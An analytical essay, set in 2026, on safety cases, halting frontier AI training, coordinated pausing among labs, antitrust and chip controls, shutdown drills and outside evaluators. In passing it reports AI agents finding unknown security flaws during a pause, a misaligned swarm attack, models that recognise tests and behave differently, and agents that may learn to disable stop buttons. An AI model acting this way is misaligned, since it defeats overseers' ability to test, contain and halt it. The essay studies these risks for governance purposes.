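*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as young, though builders of dangerous systems in other industries have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a model is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do this.

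OpenAI adopted much of this idea on September 28, 2026, during its second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a lab continues any frontier RL run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

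The documents would cover how the lab trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the approval process for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
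4. Senior leaders review everything. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

If someone later discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the lab follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The senior leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

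Giving each approver a veto is the right rule for a restart, because one doubtful approver can keep the run stopped. Under majority voting, two optimists could overrule the head of safety. But the approvers are not fully independent. The research head and the chief scientist lead the work of building the model, and all the approvers have a stake in the company's success. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

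OpenAI says the guidelines also give internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, and give auditors enough access to check them. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments, in its words, complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test claims such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. A four-month assessment would take too long to inform a decision about ending an 11-day halt. It could still help if the assessors had finished examining the model's training before the alarm and only had to consider what had changed.

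OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. They did not settle how anyone would enforce the proposal.

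The accounts of the October 1 restart describe tests and repairs rather than a finished safety case. By November 18, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced a safety case process and that this slowed its releases. It's hard to say how that process would have changed the restart decision.

### If nobody can write a convincing case

thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be far better than present practice if the company followed them fully. He does not believe that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also distrusts arguments that list the known risks and answer each one, because a much more capable model may do something that nobody listed.

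Evidence from current models supports the worry. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, but calls the subject "unsettled science". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, made a similar point about the September pause in an interview broadcast by WBOI (*OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She said companies are improvising because there is no settled way to show that a model will do what its makers want, and each company weighs the evidence a little differently.

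Statistics alone can't close the gap. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, a common rule of thumb says that its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below:

3 ÷ n

If a model passes 300 tests without misbehaving, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is 1%, at 95% confidence. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, and over a million tasks it would misbehave about 1,000 times. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the lab would need three million clean tests, all of them similar to the model's real work. The calculation is invalid if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

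A strict safety-case rule could turn a halt of a few days into an indefinite one. That would be the correct result if the danger is real and nobody knows how to control it. But leaders who foresee this will be less willing to order a halt, and once one has begun, they will be tempted to accept a weak safety case to end it.

Part of the answer is to ask for a safety case for a specific activity instead of for the model in general. It is easier to argue that one training run is safe for two weeks, on isolated machines with no internet connection and no outside users, than that the model is safe for every purpose. The lab can then write a new case each time it expands access. In September, OpenAI said it had introduced a compulsory alignment check before wider internal use of Astra, which is a small step of this kind.

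This works only as long as the containment is strong enough to hold the model. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in its systems within an 11-day pause, and a much stronger model would probably find more. The argument about isolated machines would then be harder to believe when the lab most needed it. The protocol should specify in advance what the lab will do in that case. The lab could keep the model locked and return to an earlier checkpoint or a weaker model for which its reviewers accept a safety case. Researchers would have something to work on, and nobody would have to pretend that the stronger model was safe in order to end the halt.

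## Whether a halt holds when rival labs continue

While a lab keeps its strongest model locked, its rivals can continue training theirs. For this reason, some people who take the dangers seriously oppose halting. They expect that a careful lab that stops alone will lose its position, and that a less careful lab will create the danger anyway.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two equally advanced labs, A and B, both have reason to think their next models may be dangerous. Each lab that continues adds 2 units of expected loss from a disaster for both labs. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 3 units and the other loses 3. The table gives the results, A's first. The numbers are again invented.

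| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| A continues | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather they both stop than both continue, but A does one unit better by continuing, whatever B does. If B stops, A gets +1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −4 by continuing and −5 by stopping. B faces the same choice, so both continue.

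A lab in this game should stop if the danger its own work adds outweighs the value of the lead it would give up. A lab that is far ahead can therefore stop more easily. If A loses only 1 unit of its lead by halting, stopping alone gives it −2 − 1 = −3, which is better than −4.

Evidence of danger can have the same effect if both labs see it. Suppose a test shows that each lab's work adds 4 units of expected loss instead of 2. If the other lab continues, stopping gives −4 − 3 = −7 and continuing gives −8. If the other lab stops, stopping gives 0 and continuing gives −4 + 3 = −1. Each lab therefore does better by stopping, whatever the other does. But if A stops and keeps the test result to itself, B will continue and A will end up with −7, so a lab that halts has a selfish reason to tell its rivals why.

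Verification lets labs make promises that depend on each other. With the original numbers, suppose both labs agree to stop for a fixed period, and each will restart as soon as it catches the other cheating. If A cheats secretly for a fraction f of the period, it gets:

f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−4) = 5f − 4

A gets 0 by stopping honestly, so it gains from cheating only if f is above 0.8. To prevent that gain, inspectors would have to catch A before four-fifths of the halt had passed. That doesn't sound hard if gains and losses build up evenly, as the calculation assumes. But if a few weeks of secret work could produce a decisive jump in capability, inspectors would have to be much faster.

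The longer a lab halts, the more of its lead it also risks, so competition becomes a serious objection only when a halt has lasted for weeks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety requirements. The one exception tied to other developers let Anthropic loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, so Anthropic had promised to stop whether or not its rivals did.

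Anthropic faced a small version of the choice between halting and keeping pace with rivals in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared. Anthropic released it only days late, but Amodei still called the delay painful.

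Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It no longer promises to hold back a model for lack of safeguards unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. That situation is the top right-hand cell of the table. The new condition fits the game, in which only a lab with a large lead can stop alone without losing much.

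However, the condition may almost never apply, because the leading labs are usually close together and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter by a software developer, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic will never have to keep that promise, because at least one rival will always refuse.

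The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge in the same month that it described ruling out its threshold for automated AI research as "increasingly difficult". A promise to stop is most useful when a lab can no longer show that its models are safe, and Anthropic dropped this one after 29 months, as that point approached. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, and rivals had never made an equally broad promise. A pledge also gives the public false comfort if the lab no longer believes it would keep it. The July version of the policy still leaves Anthropic free to pause but seldom requires it to.

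### Delays that labs chose alone

Labs have sometimes delayed their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. Amodei said in remarks published by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

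On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

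The company has used the time for security and alignment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A six-week delay amounts to about 1.7 points on Epoch's capabilities index at the trend of 15 points a year, so outsiders could not detect it from a model's scores. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. On that estimate, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week delay would have then.

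Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see training start. Its author still believes the company did delay something, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that the company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9.

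Anthropic chose to wait when delay was relatively cheap. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argues that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week lost at that stage is expensive. A lab that has not yet started pretraining has no finished product sitting idle and can use its chips for other work. In an emergency, a lab can't choose when to halt.

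Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay.

Meanwhile, the rest of the industry carried on. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and in early December thezvi's *AI #197* described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. OpenAI says its own September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore shown that a lab can stop some of its work for weeks while rivals continue. Anthropic has also held back finished models for months, but neither company is known to have halted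 training for months, which is roughly how long a leading lab stays ahead of its rivals.

### How labs could stop together

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in 2023 that one lab's dangerous test result should stop similar work everywhere. The scheme would work like this:

1. A lab or an outside auditor tests a frontier model and finds a sufficiently dangerous capability.
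2. The lab stops training that model and similar ones. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and does not publish related research.
3. The lab warns other developers directly, in public or through a third party.
4. Those developers stop work on similar models too.
5. The lab contains the model and finds out why it failed the test, ideally with an outside body overseeing the work. Other developers add safeguards to their own models.
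6. Work resumes once the models pass a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The warning in step 3 gives rivals the evidence they need to reassess the danger, and the shared pause means nobody gains a lead. But Alaga and Schuett doubt that rival labs could investigate a model together, given confidentiality and competition law.

They leave two important terms undefined: how dangerous a capability must be, and which models count as similar. The lack of a definition for similar models would have mattered in August 2026. OpenAI's announcement about Astra could have served as the warning, but Anthropic and Google would then have had to decide whether their own models were similar enough to require a halt, and each would have had a strong commercial reason to decide they were not.

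The paper describes four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What makes labs comply | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each lab for itself | Nobody can enforce it |
| Contract between labs | Financial penalties | The labs together | A lab can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Shared auditor | Agreements with the auditor | The auditor | Labs must trust one organisation with great power |
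| Law | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator | Slow to pass, and open to lobbying |

Alaga and Schuett think that the shared auditor currently offers the best balance of usefulness and feasibility, and that the law should eventually require pausing. They acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

A voluntary halt has a rough precedent in biology. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Researchers appear to have complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following February. But few of them had investors waiting for results, and the request covered only some kinds of experiment.

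Labs could abuse a shared pause. A leader might declare a false alarm to hold back competitors, and a lab that is behind might do so to gain time to catch up. Public test methods and protection for whistleblowers would make this riskier for the lab. Labs may also keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause. When large training runs resume, these improvements would all take effect at once and could cause the kind of sudden jump that a halt protocol is meant to handle. The pause would therefore have to cover some research as well as large training runs.

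### The antitrust problem

Rival labs that agree to halt together may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

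*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggests several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each lab could promise to pause without discussing it with the others. A lab that finds a danger could describe it without mentioning its own plans or urging anyone else to stop. An auditor could pass on the warning so that the labs don't communicate directly. The labs could also consult the antitrust authorities first. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers and recommend getting a legal opinion.

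A lab that halts its own model has made no agreement with anyone, so the legal problem of coordinating with rivals does not arise. That problem is most acute when labs jointly decide how long to stop or when to restart, which are also the decisions they would most want to agree on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

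### What the July letter and the labs' leaders asked for

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for an international capacity to slow AI development. Signatories did not have to agree that this capacity should ever be used. In their comments on the letter, some doubted that slowing down would do any good, while others were more worried about the present pace.

The letter's signatories also differ from people who want a full stop. thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. thezvi believes most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and only want to avoid something far faster. A system built to do that might limit how far labs can automate AI research, but give no one the power to halt a dangerous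 model.

Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because they would let outsiders verify the other steps. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He had changed his mind about speed because of AI systems' growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that a swarm with the same misalignment but greater abilities could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

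In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would persuade the company, so this promise is much less specific than the one it made in 2023.

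thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his real objection is the cost of stopping alone, and verification could answer it. If he would not, he disagrees with the game's premise that both labs are better off stopping. thezvi also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely.

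Although Amodei rejects a general pause, the law he proposes would let regulators halt work on a single model. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that labs could not cross without matching improvements in safety. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. The wait would apply to every frontier lab, so no lab would fall behind another by observing it. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

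Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that common standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground to rivals. The article follows a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted labs to agree on measures of progress and on the better monitoring they would need before passing each threshold.

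As the main measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next fragment)

If a model gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower figure. But the figure also depends on which text the lab uses and how it divides words into fragments, so two equally good models can have different perplexities. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that labs' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them. A halt agreement based on this measure would need a common test run by someone other than the labs.

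### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

If every lab stops, the leading lab keeps its lead, and critics of Anthropic have long suspected that this is the point. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring officials into writing rules that favour it. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences.

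Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the fullest version of the case after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that only companies that can afford large legal teams can comply with such rules, so those companies will end up writing them and shutting newcomers out. He also thinks Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but ignores the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off.

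Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubts that the fears are a tactic and sees a real disagreement about the technology. But rules proposed sincerely can still entrench the companies that ask for them. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, but a start-up would face the full cost just as it began to catch up. Cutting that cost, perhaps by having a public body pay for the tests, would answer the objection better than promises about motives.

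The objection is weaker against a halt that one lab imposes on itself, because that lab loses revenue and its competitors don't have to do anything.

### Less careful developers and the Chinese labs

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge assumes that the labs which overtake a careful one will be less careful. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is true of US labs, but they can more easily estimate how far behind Chinese labs are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six to seven months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-week halt by every US lab would cut the US lead by about a fifth.

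Chinese labs might not keep their pace if US labs halted, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If US labs delayed their releases by six months, Chinese labs would have no new public models to learn from in that time, and the true gap might stay the same or grow.

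Restricting US labs' computing power would cost more of the lead, though less than it seems, because each step in capability takes several times more computing than the last. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. If a lab in that position gave up half its chips, it would fall behind by:

log 2 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.32 years, or about four months

This assumes that its algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which is optimistic because researchers also need chips for experiments. ChinaTalk concludes that US labs could slow down and probably keep part of their lead. It did not examine a complete stop lasting many months, during which Chinese labs could eventually overtake the last American models and no longer have more advanced ones to follow.

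In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much a lead is worth, while agreeing that the United States can't simply stop if China continues. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If it wouldn't, the 3 units in the game are too high, and labs would lose less by stopping alone than they believe.

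### Why a long halt would need control of chips

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, on trust and without a treaty. The suspension held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Each side could at least detect the other's large explosions from a distance. A training run is harder to detect because it produces no comparable signal, and a lab could restart one in a data centre that already runs other software.

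Inspectors can, however, count chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes a huge number of them, along with a great deal of electricity. In late 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a long halt, published a draft treaty based on this. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. If each H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the limit:

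10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

A group that hid a small cluster would therefore not get far, as long as algorithms stayed the same. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could do in about seven months what had once taken five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better algorithms, and such research is far harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips.

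For now, governments mainly use chip controls to keep ahead. Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and wants democracies to protect their large lead in it. Amodei likewise supports both safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. A treaty to enforce a halt would need some of the same records of chip ownership as these controls, but it would also have to open American data centres to foreign inspection. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which either could use to warn the other but which does not oblige either to stop.

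## How a protocol is rehearsed, checked and made binding

Inspectors who count chips can tell whether a rival is able to train a large model, but not whether a lab could stop its own model tonight. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a test for that. A lab that claims somebody can stop its work should be able to supply four things:

1. A person with defined authority, who can later explain the decision. A committee or a job title does not count.
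2. The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
3. A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
4. A stop that staff have used, or have tested with independent observers watching. Failing that, the lab should admit that neither has happened.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule does fairly well on this test. It has a date (August 2026) and a number, and OpenAI has since halted real work. But OpenAI states only that it expects staff to pause, so it is unclear who would answer for a failure to pause. Most of what outsiders know about the September halt also comes from OpenAI.

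Frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert, or that earlier safeguards are poor. *Who Can Say No?* therefore gives more weight to decisions that changed after somebody objected, before anyone had to order a stop.

### Why an untested stop is only a claim

A halt works only if all its parts work. Suppose it has to reach eight things, from the training run to the agents' passwords, and staff have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of a complete halt is:

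0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

If practice raises each chance to 99%, the combined chance rises to 92%. A fast tool such as OpenAI's Control Room covers only one of the parts.

Many faults that can spoil a halt don't show up in the written plan. A phone number may be out of date, or a program may restart jobs that fail. In July, OpenAI found a leftover checkpoint six days after staff had reported that its model family was shut down. A drill on a harmless model might have exposed the same gap in the records.

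Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. Twelve monthly drills without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 25%, using the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of drills. The real rate may be higher than the drills suggest if staff knew when each one was coming.

### How to rehearse a halt

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would run a halt work through an invented emergency together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) recommends regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses, involving AI companies, the firms that supply computing power, and government agencies. The paper lists these exercises under recovery, the last phase of China's emergency system, but a lab can hold them before it has an emergency of its own by using incidents from elsewhere.

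OpenAI's near miss of June 27 would make a good scenario. The facilitator would give the team only what the responders knew that day, ask whether to stop the test, and then reveal more facts in stages. The facilitator would need to disguise the details, because people in the industry now know how it ended. Some scenarios should turn out to be harmless, so that people don't learn that the right answer is always to halt.

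The exercise should continue after the last known copy is off, until the team tries to restart, because the decision to restart is the one most likely to undo the team's work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses. If responders relax containment too early, they have to start again, because the system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

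A live stop tests the machinery on a real training run. Staff order a halt without warning most of the people involved, check that every copy has stopped, and resume from the last checkpoint. A one-hour halt each quarter takes up 4 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.05%, plus the time needed to restart. Netflix has done something similar since the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss.

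Drills that interrupt live reinforcement learning need extra care. Perez cites a 2016 paper in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong warn that a learning agent may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. If a drill lowers the scores of the attempts it cuts short, training will favour any behaviour that avoids the drill. Leaving those attempts out of the scoring should reduce the problem.

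Somebody should also send a forged order during a drill, to test whether the controls really check who gave it.

Sending a timed message tests whether a warning reaches people who can act on it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the State Department regularly rehearses CRITIC, the warning system that cut delivery times to the White House to under an hour, and aims to deliver each simulated message in under ten minutes. She suggests these exercises as a model for AI drills. Ten minutes would take a third of the half-hour that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

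The most detailed public account of CRITIC dates from 1979, and the figures for the system measure how fast messages travelled, not whether officials did anything useful with them. In a test, a lab should therefore stop the clock only when a named person has read the message and made a decision. It should run some tests at night, when the usual contact is on leave.

### Exercises that people have published

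Zhang et al. and Gruetzemacher describe what to prepare for, but they report no drill in which a lab faced a sudden jump in capability. Two earlier exercises covered part of the problem. In one, held in June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. It dealt with protecting AI systems from attack, not with a developer having to stop its own model. A playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents followed in January 2025.

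The other is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and AI companies. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and three colleagues published facilitators' observations from 43 games, including how races between teams made the situation less stable. These observations can reveal mistakes that players tend to make, but they are weak evidence of how real executives would behave. The game also doesn't require any player to find and stop a running program.

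Labs may hold drills that they don't publish. OpenAI's attacks on its own systems in September were a live test of containment, but not of who orders a halt or how long the order takes to reach everyone.

Rehearsals inside one company also miss failures of coordination between companies. A lab may expect its cloud provider to cut off access, while the provider expects the lab to do it. Mengesha proposes a registry to expose such gaps in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and test them against one another. Drills and real incidents would then lead to new scenarios.

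Companies might have to put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha expects resistance because a written trigger limits managers' freedom and each company would bear the full cost of preparations that mostly benefit others. Nobody has tried the registry yet, so its effect on a real halt is unknown.

### What outsiders can see and stop

A registry can compare plans on paper, but someone still has to check what happens inside the lab. The table compares existing and proposed outside reviewers.

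| Outsider | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, as Anthropic proposed in September | What an employee can see | Nothing, but they may publish |
| External auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 | Depends on the company | Nothing |
| Verification organisations in a Connecticut pilot, 2027–2030 | What companies that volunteer agree to show | Nothing |
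| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing |
| The European Commission | A general-purpose model, if it requests access | The model's availability on the EU market |
| The supervisor that *Who Can Say No?* proposes | What an employee can see | Large new training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a sandbox |

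By December 2026, OpenAI had outside assessors under contract, but the team from Apollo Research was due to stay only four months. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data on its pace of research, but that review does not show that permanent evaluators have started work. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also welcomed Amodei's proposal in September, but of the leaders who responded that day, only Altman committed his company to it.

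*Who Can Say No?* reduces McGraw's worry that embedded evaluators will not stay objective to the practical questions of who can fire the evaluator and who pays the evaluator's pension. NASA requires separate checks of software that astronauts' lives depend on. The checkers have their own technical judgement, managers and budget, because independence in only one of these is not enough. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron for millions of dollars in fees while it approved Enron's books, and both firms collapsed.

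Career ties are a problem as well as money, because the people who can interpret training logs have often worked for a lab or will want to later. *Who Can Say No?* recommends fixed terms and a waiting period before an outsider can join the lab's payroll. It also recommends that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that others can see if they never use their power. A team that stays for only four months has little time to become loyal to the company, but its successors have to learn the systems from the beginning.

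Even an evaluator with no authority to stop anything needs no new powers to watch a drill and publish how long it took. This would provide the independent observation that the fourth part of the test requires.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often people stopped AI systems that were doing harm, and to identify what was missing when they didn't. He used the May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 from the same fixed instructions, without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements under a written procedure and reviewed the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

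In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The other 209 came from companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable stop and did not use it. Rehearsal and protection for staff could help most with cases like these. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

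The pattern reverses for systems that act over several steps with little supervision. Of the 35 such cases where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology for it. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about whether a lab needs better shutdown tools for its AI agents.

The 80% figure also isn't a failure rate for AI in general, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a successful stop is less likely to make the news. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study records no stop.

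Some of the classifications are uncertain. In the retained incidents, the two language models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which helped bring the figure to 506. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable technology for screening such content would move many of those cases to the other category.

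### What the law requires

In his second study, Perez looked for rules that could fill the gap in authority. He examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies, and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four mainly let officials suspend a service or require a company to withdraw it.

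None of the forty fully explains how several organisations should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when they may restart. China has a partial rule on preservation, which requires a provider of human-like AI services that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the records. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated institution supports it.

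The count of seven in forty depends on what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem and don't require a stop. If they counted as one entry, the share would be seven in 28. He left out laws for particular activities, such as driving, and did not examine every country. The company policies he included come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adding xAI's framework would not change the count, because it isn't binding.

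Four measures deserve a closer look, because they come up most often in debates about a red button.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach a model in training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes |
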